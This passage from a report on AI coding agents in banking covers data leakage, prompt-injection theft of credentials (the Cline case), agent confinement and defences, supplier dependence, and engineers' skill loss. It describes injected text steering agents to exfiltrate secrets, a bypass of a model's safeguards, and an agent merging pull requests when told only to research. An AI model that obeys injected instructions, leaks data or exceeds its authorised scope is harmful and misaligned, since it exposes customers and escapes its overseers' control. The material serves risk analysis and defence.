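A bank's data can leave its systems even when no one attacks them. The harness sends the model whatever the agent reads, so if an engineer leaves real payment records in a test file and the model runs on a supplier's computers, those records are sent outside the bank. Hosting arrangements like MUFG's can control where the data go, and using test data without real customer information makes a mistake much less serious.

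The code can also leak data. In the study by Improta and colleagues, the most common security finding in Java was code that writes sensitive information to a log. The scanner found 3,736 cases in the human-written code and between 6,915 and 30,031 in the code from each AI model. For example, an agent looking for a fault might add a line that logs each payment in full. If nobody removes it, the bank's monitoring system may copy customers' names and account numbers to people who have no reason to see them.

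Attackers can also make an agent leak data or use it to reach credentials, as in the Cline case. Public evidence is stronger for stolen credentials than for customer data leaked through a firm's coding agent. That may partly reflect what firms disclose, since a release published with a stolen token is publicly visible, while a data leak can go unreported.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

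An attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to secrets and can send information out. Cline's issue-sorting system had all three abilities, the last two by way of the shared storage. Removing any one of them breaks the chain:

| Ability removed | Why the theft fails | Cost for a bank's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | The attacker can't give the agent an instruction | It can't use outside websites or customers' own fault reports |
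| Access to secrets | The agent has nothing valuable to send | It can't work on confidential code or log in to internal systems |
| Sending information out | The secret stays inside | It can't download libraries or call outside services |

The agent writing the date filter might read a customer's complaint in the original request and the documentation of an outside calendar library. Both are untrusted text, even if the complaint came through the bank's own ticket system. The agent also has a credential for the repository, and the bank's code is also confidential. Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach is therefore hard, and it is usually more practical to stop the agent from sending data out.

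The bank could divide the work between two agents. One would collect the documentation, with access to the internet but not to internal systems. The other would write the code, with access to the repository but not to the internet. An instruction hidden in the documentation might still reach the second agent. That agent couldn't send the code to a stranger, but it could damage its own branch or add a harmful line to its pull request.

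A network block can also leave less obvious ways for data to leak. An agent that may comment on a public website can put a secret in a comment. It could also write code that sends customers' data out after release, when the program runs in production with more access than the agent had. Code review therefore remains part of the defence even when the agent is well confined.

Agents can also exceed their authorised scope without any outside text prompting them. At Manji's startup, for example, an agent merged two pull requests although it had been told only to research and report.

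### Defences with measured results

Besides Anthropic's test of its classifier for risky actions, there are results for three cheap changes to what the agent reads:

| Defence | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence reminder to write secure code | GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure, working code rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent | Most tasks remained insecure, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points |
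| A warning not to copy existing bugs | It removed the harm from insecure neighbouring code for Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction |
| Removing hidden comments from GitHub text | None of the 43 collected attacks worked on any of the five models | It also removes legitimate hidden instructions, and visible attacks remain |

The reminder is worth adding to a firm's standing instructions because it barely reduced the share of working code in the test by Wu, Ge and colleagues. But it helped little on tasks about withholding information, so a bank should write down its rules on who may see which data and test them separately.

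Sun and colleagues found that the warning about existing bugs had a side effect, as agents that received it gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all the code around them, good or bad. Repairing the old code would address the cause, but this could take years at a bank with millions of lines. The bank could start with the files its agents read most often.

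### Defences that are only recommended

For the broader controls, banks have to rely mostly on expert advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's view that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that defenders should focus on reducing its impact. The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026), the US agency among them, announced on 1 May, recommends narrow permissions and low-risk uses. Neither publication measures how many attacks on coding agents these steps would stop.

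That objection is weaker against narrow permissions than against a filter. A filter has to recognise each attack, so its value depends on how often it fails. An agent that can't reach a credential can't leak it, however persuasive the attacker's text is. But a firm may not have closed every route to the credential, as Cline's shared storage shows.

After the attack, Cline stopped using shared storage in any job that handles publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived publishing token with a system that ties each release to a particular build. It also decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell access. Rizwan doesn't report any tests of these changes, but each closes a route the attack could have used.

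The company had checked that its old token was gone by looking at a management page, which showed no active tokens. It now tests the credential itself to make sure it no longer works.

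## Dependence on model suppliers and loss of engineers' understanding

Unlike attacks and outages, two other risks build up over months. A firm can come to rely on a model that its supplier or a government may take away, and its engineers can stop understanding the code they answer for. The evidence on suppliers comes from press reports, many based on unnamed sources, and from one supplier's own statements. Randomised experiments have studied understanding, but mostly with older assistants rather than agents.

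### Goldman and JPMorgan in Hong Kong

In April 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed sources, reported that Goldman Sachs staff in Hong Kong had lost access to Anthropic's Claude models a few weeks earlier (relayed in Arámburo, 2026, *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports*). Goldman had consulted Anthropic, read its contract with the company strictly and concluded that its Hong Kong employees should not use any Anthropic product. Anthropic said that it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong.

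Goldman seems to have offered the tool in Hong Kong until it looked more closely at the terms. None of the reports mentions a new law or a decision by Anthropic to cut the bank off. finews.asia's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Usage in Hong Kong* connects the case to American companies' fear that users in China will train rival models on their output, but neither Goldman nor Anthropic has publicly given that reason.

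Gemini and ChatGPT remained on the bank's internal platform, a source told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says*. A banker could use either one to summarize a document, but an engineer whose instruction files and skills were written for Claude Code would have had more to redo. The reports are about bankers, and it is unclear from them whether any engineers lost a coding agent.

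Stanciuc (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* that JPMorgan had removed Claude from its list of approved models in Hong Kong by June, also because of the licence wording. Two large banks have reached the same conclusion, so any firm that gives one supplier's agent to engineers in many countries has good reason to check which countries its contract covers.

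### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

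The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*, Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same.

Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after 19 days, starting with its own platform and Claude Code. It promised to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". A bank that uses Claude through AWS, as MUFG's main bank does, can therefore wait longer than one that buys directly from Anthropic.

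The service had also changed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) describes a new classifier that looks for requests resembling the reported technique and sends them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, adds that some routine coding and debugging requests would also go to Opus 4.8, so a coding agent could switch models partway through a task. A bank that had tested Fable 5 on its own code would get some replies from a different model, and would need a log of which model produced each reply to trace a fault.

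The suspension probably did little harm to firms, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order covering a model that a bank had used for a year would have done much more harm. A notice period in the contract would not have helped, since Anthropic had to comply immediately.

A narrower ban that let only US nationals use a model could also cause trouble. Most of Deutsche Bank's many engineers in India would lose access, and so would their colleagues in New York who are not US nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that customers should consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

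### Why switching models is expensive

Goldman's model gateway and Deutsche Bank's ADA platform are designed to let each bank change models centrally. Connecting a new model is easier than getting an agent to behave as intended with it, because engineers have revised the agent's instruction files, skills and tool descriptions to suit the old model. For example, the one-sentence reminder to write secure code helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a bank that relied on it would lose most of the benefit if it moved from the first model to the second.

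Tests can be tuned to one model too. Suppose the old model often stored money as floating-point numbers, so the bank wrote a test for that. The new model may never make this mistake but may often confuse time zones, which the bank did not test because the old model handled them well. The new model could pass every existing test and still be less reliable than the old one.

Retesting takes a lot of work. In a hypothetical example, a bank with 40 skills tests each one on 25 past tasks, and repeats each test three times because results vary, which makes 3,000 runs. If an engineer takes ten minutes to judge each result, that is 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. The banks haven't published how much work a switch takes.

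The software company that He and colleagues studied seems to have switched tools smoothly. It stopped using Cursor in February 2026 and still reached its output target two months later. But its developers had already had Claude Code for seven months, and Cursor can also run Anthropic's models, so the company may have changed the tool without changing the model. A bank that lost a model overnight would have no such overlap. It could create one by sending perhaps a tenth of its tasks to a second supplier all year, but it would then have to maintain two sets of instructions.

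An in-house tool such as MUFG's protects a bank from losing a particular product, but the tool still needs a model. The bank could use its own computers to run an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its maker publishes for others to use. Nobody could then switch the model off remotely, though the licence might still restrict its use and it might be weaker on hard tasks.

An exit plan should specify which work would stop if a model became unavailable, which would move to another model and which people would do by hand. If AI raises output as much as He and colleagues estimate, losing it would cut output by about a third, provided that engineers could still program as well as they did before they used AI.

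### What developers learn when AI helps

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) suggests that people learn less about unfamiliar code when AI helps them write it. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers who regularly used Python to work with or without an AI assistant, 26 in each group. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, then took a quiz without AI.

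The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a statistically significant and fairly large gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test a skill that reviewers of agents' code need. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out what each error meant.

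Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How developers used AI | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
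| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in the library. The table can't establish that asking for explanations helps, but it is a reason to test whether it does.

The experiment also took about an hour and paid a flat fee to people who would probably never need Trio again. They were told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study the code. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, but the result runs against the company's commercial interest. The assistant was a chat program running GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less human participation, but didn't test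 this.

Failing to learn a new library is also different from losing a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments don't by themselves establish durable skill loss. The closest evidence it cites is a medical study in which doctors at several centres found adenomas, a kind of growth, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

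Other trials give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days later, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied traditionally. It also describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help lowered people's later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no statistically significant effect in two laboratory experiments with German students learning Python.

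### Whether other developers can extend the code

He and colleagues cite research that links AI coding to weaker understanding, but they also cite an experiment that found no disadvantage for developers who later worked on AI-assisted code. In that experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 new developers to extend the resulting programs without AI.

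The new developers took a median of 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the AI-assisted code taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either.

This result offers limited reassurance. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people for the second stage but had 75, which gave them about a 57 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 per cent chance of detecting a small one. They collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly from users of tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Developers using these tools still wrote or steered much of the code, so the result may not hold for code written by agents.

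The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Shen and Tamkin tested what developers had learned from writing a program, while Borg and colleagues tested how easily a developer who hadn't written a program could work on it. An engineer could merge a clear, well-organised payment service from an agent and know very little about it, though a colleague might still be able to extend it in an afternoon.

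That may be good enough for a small web application, but it is much less adequate for a bank's ledger, where a newcomer can't read millions of lines before making a change. If payments stop at 3 am, the bank needs someone who already knows which systems the payment service calls and what happens when one is slow. Neither experiment tested that kind of knowledge.

### Junior engineers and future reviewers

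According to eFinancialCareers, Goldman partner Chris Churchman is among those concerned that bankers who spend their time adjusting AI systems and relying on the output will gradually lose their analytical skills and judgement. This is an opinion relayed by a columnist, who offers no measurements. The concern would also apply to engineers, since reviewers need judgement to reject code that looks right but is wrong.

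Experienced engineers learned to program before agents arrived, but their successors may get less practice. A bank might once have given a task like the date filter to a new recruit. The recruit would have chosen the wrong date, a colleague would have commented on it, and the recruit would have remembered that a payment has two dates. If an agent does the task, the recruit may never learn this from a colleague.

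A bank could also hire fewer recruits because agents have taken over some of their simple work. The effect on code review would take years to appear. Suppose a bank has 1,000 experienced reviewers and 8 per cent leave each year. If recruits need five years to become reviewers and half of them leave first, the bank must hire 160 a year to replace its losses. If it cuts hiring to 80, the number of reviewers stays the same for five years, because earlier recruits are still completing their training. Ten years after the cut, the bank has about 830 reviewers, and its agents may be producing far more code than before.

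Public data don't yet show whether this is happening. The learning trials lasted hours or weeks, and none followed recruits until they became reviewers. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI increased the number of pull requests developers submitted by similar amounts across seniority levels, but that number is a poor measure of how much junior developers learned. Even a clear drop in junior hiring would be hard to interpret, since firms also hire fewer people when business is poor.

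A bank could set aside some tasks for recruits to do without an agent, and ask them to explain each change before they merge it. It would have to supervise these exercises, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35 and 25 per cent of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

It could also run an occasional drill in which a team repairs a planted fault in a test system with its agents switched off. This would show whether the engineers still understand their code and whether people could realistically take over the work, as the exit plan assumes.
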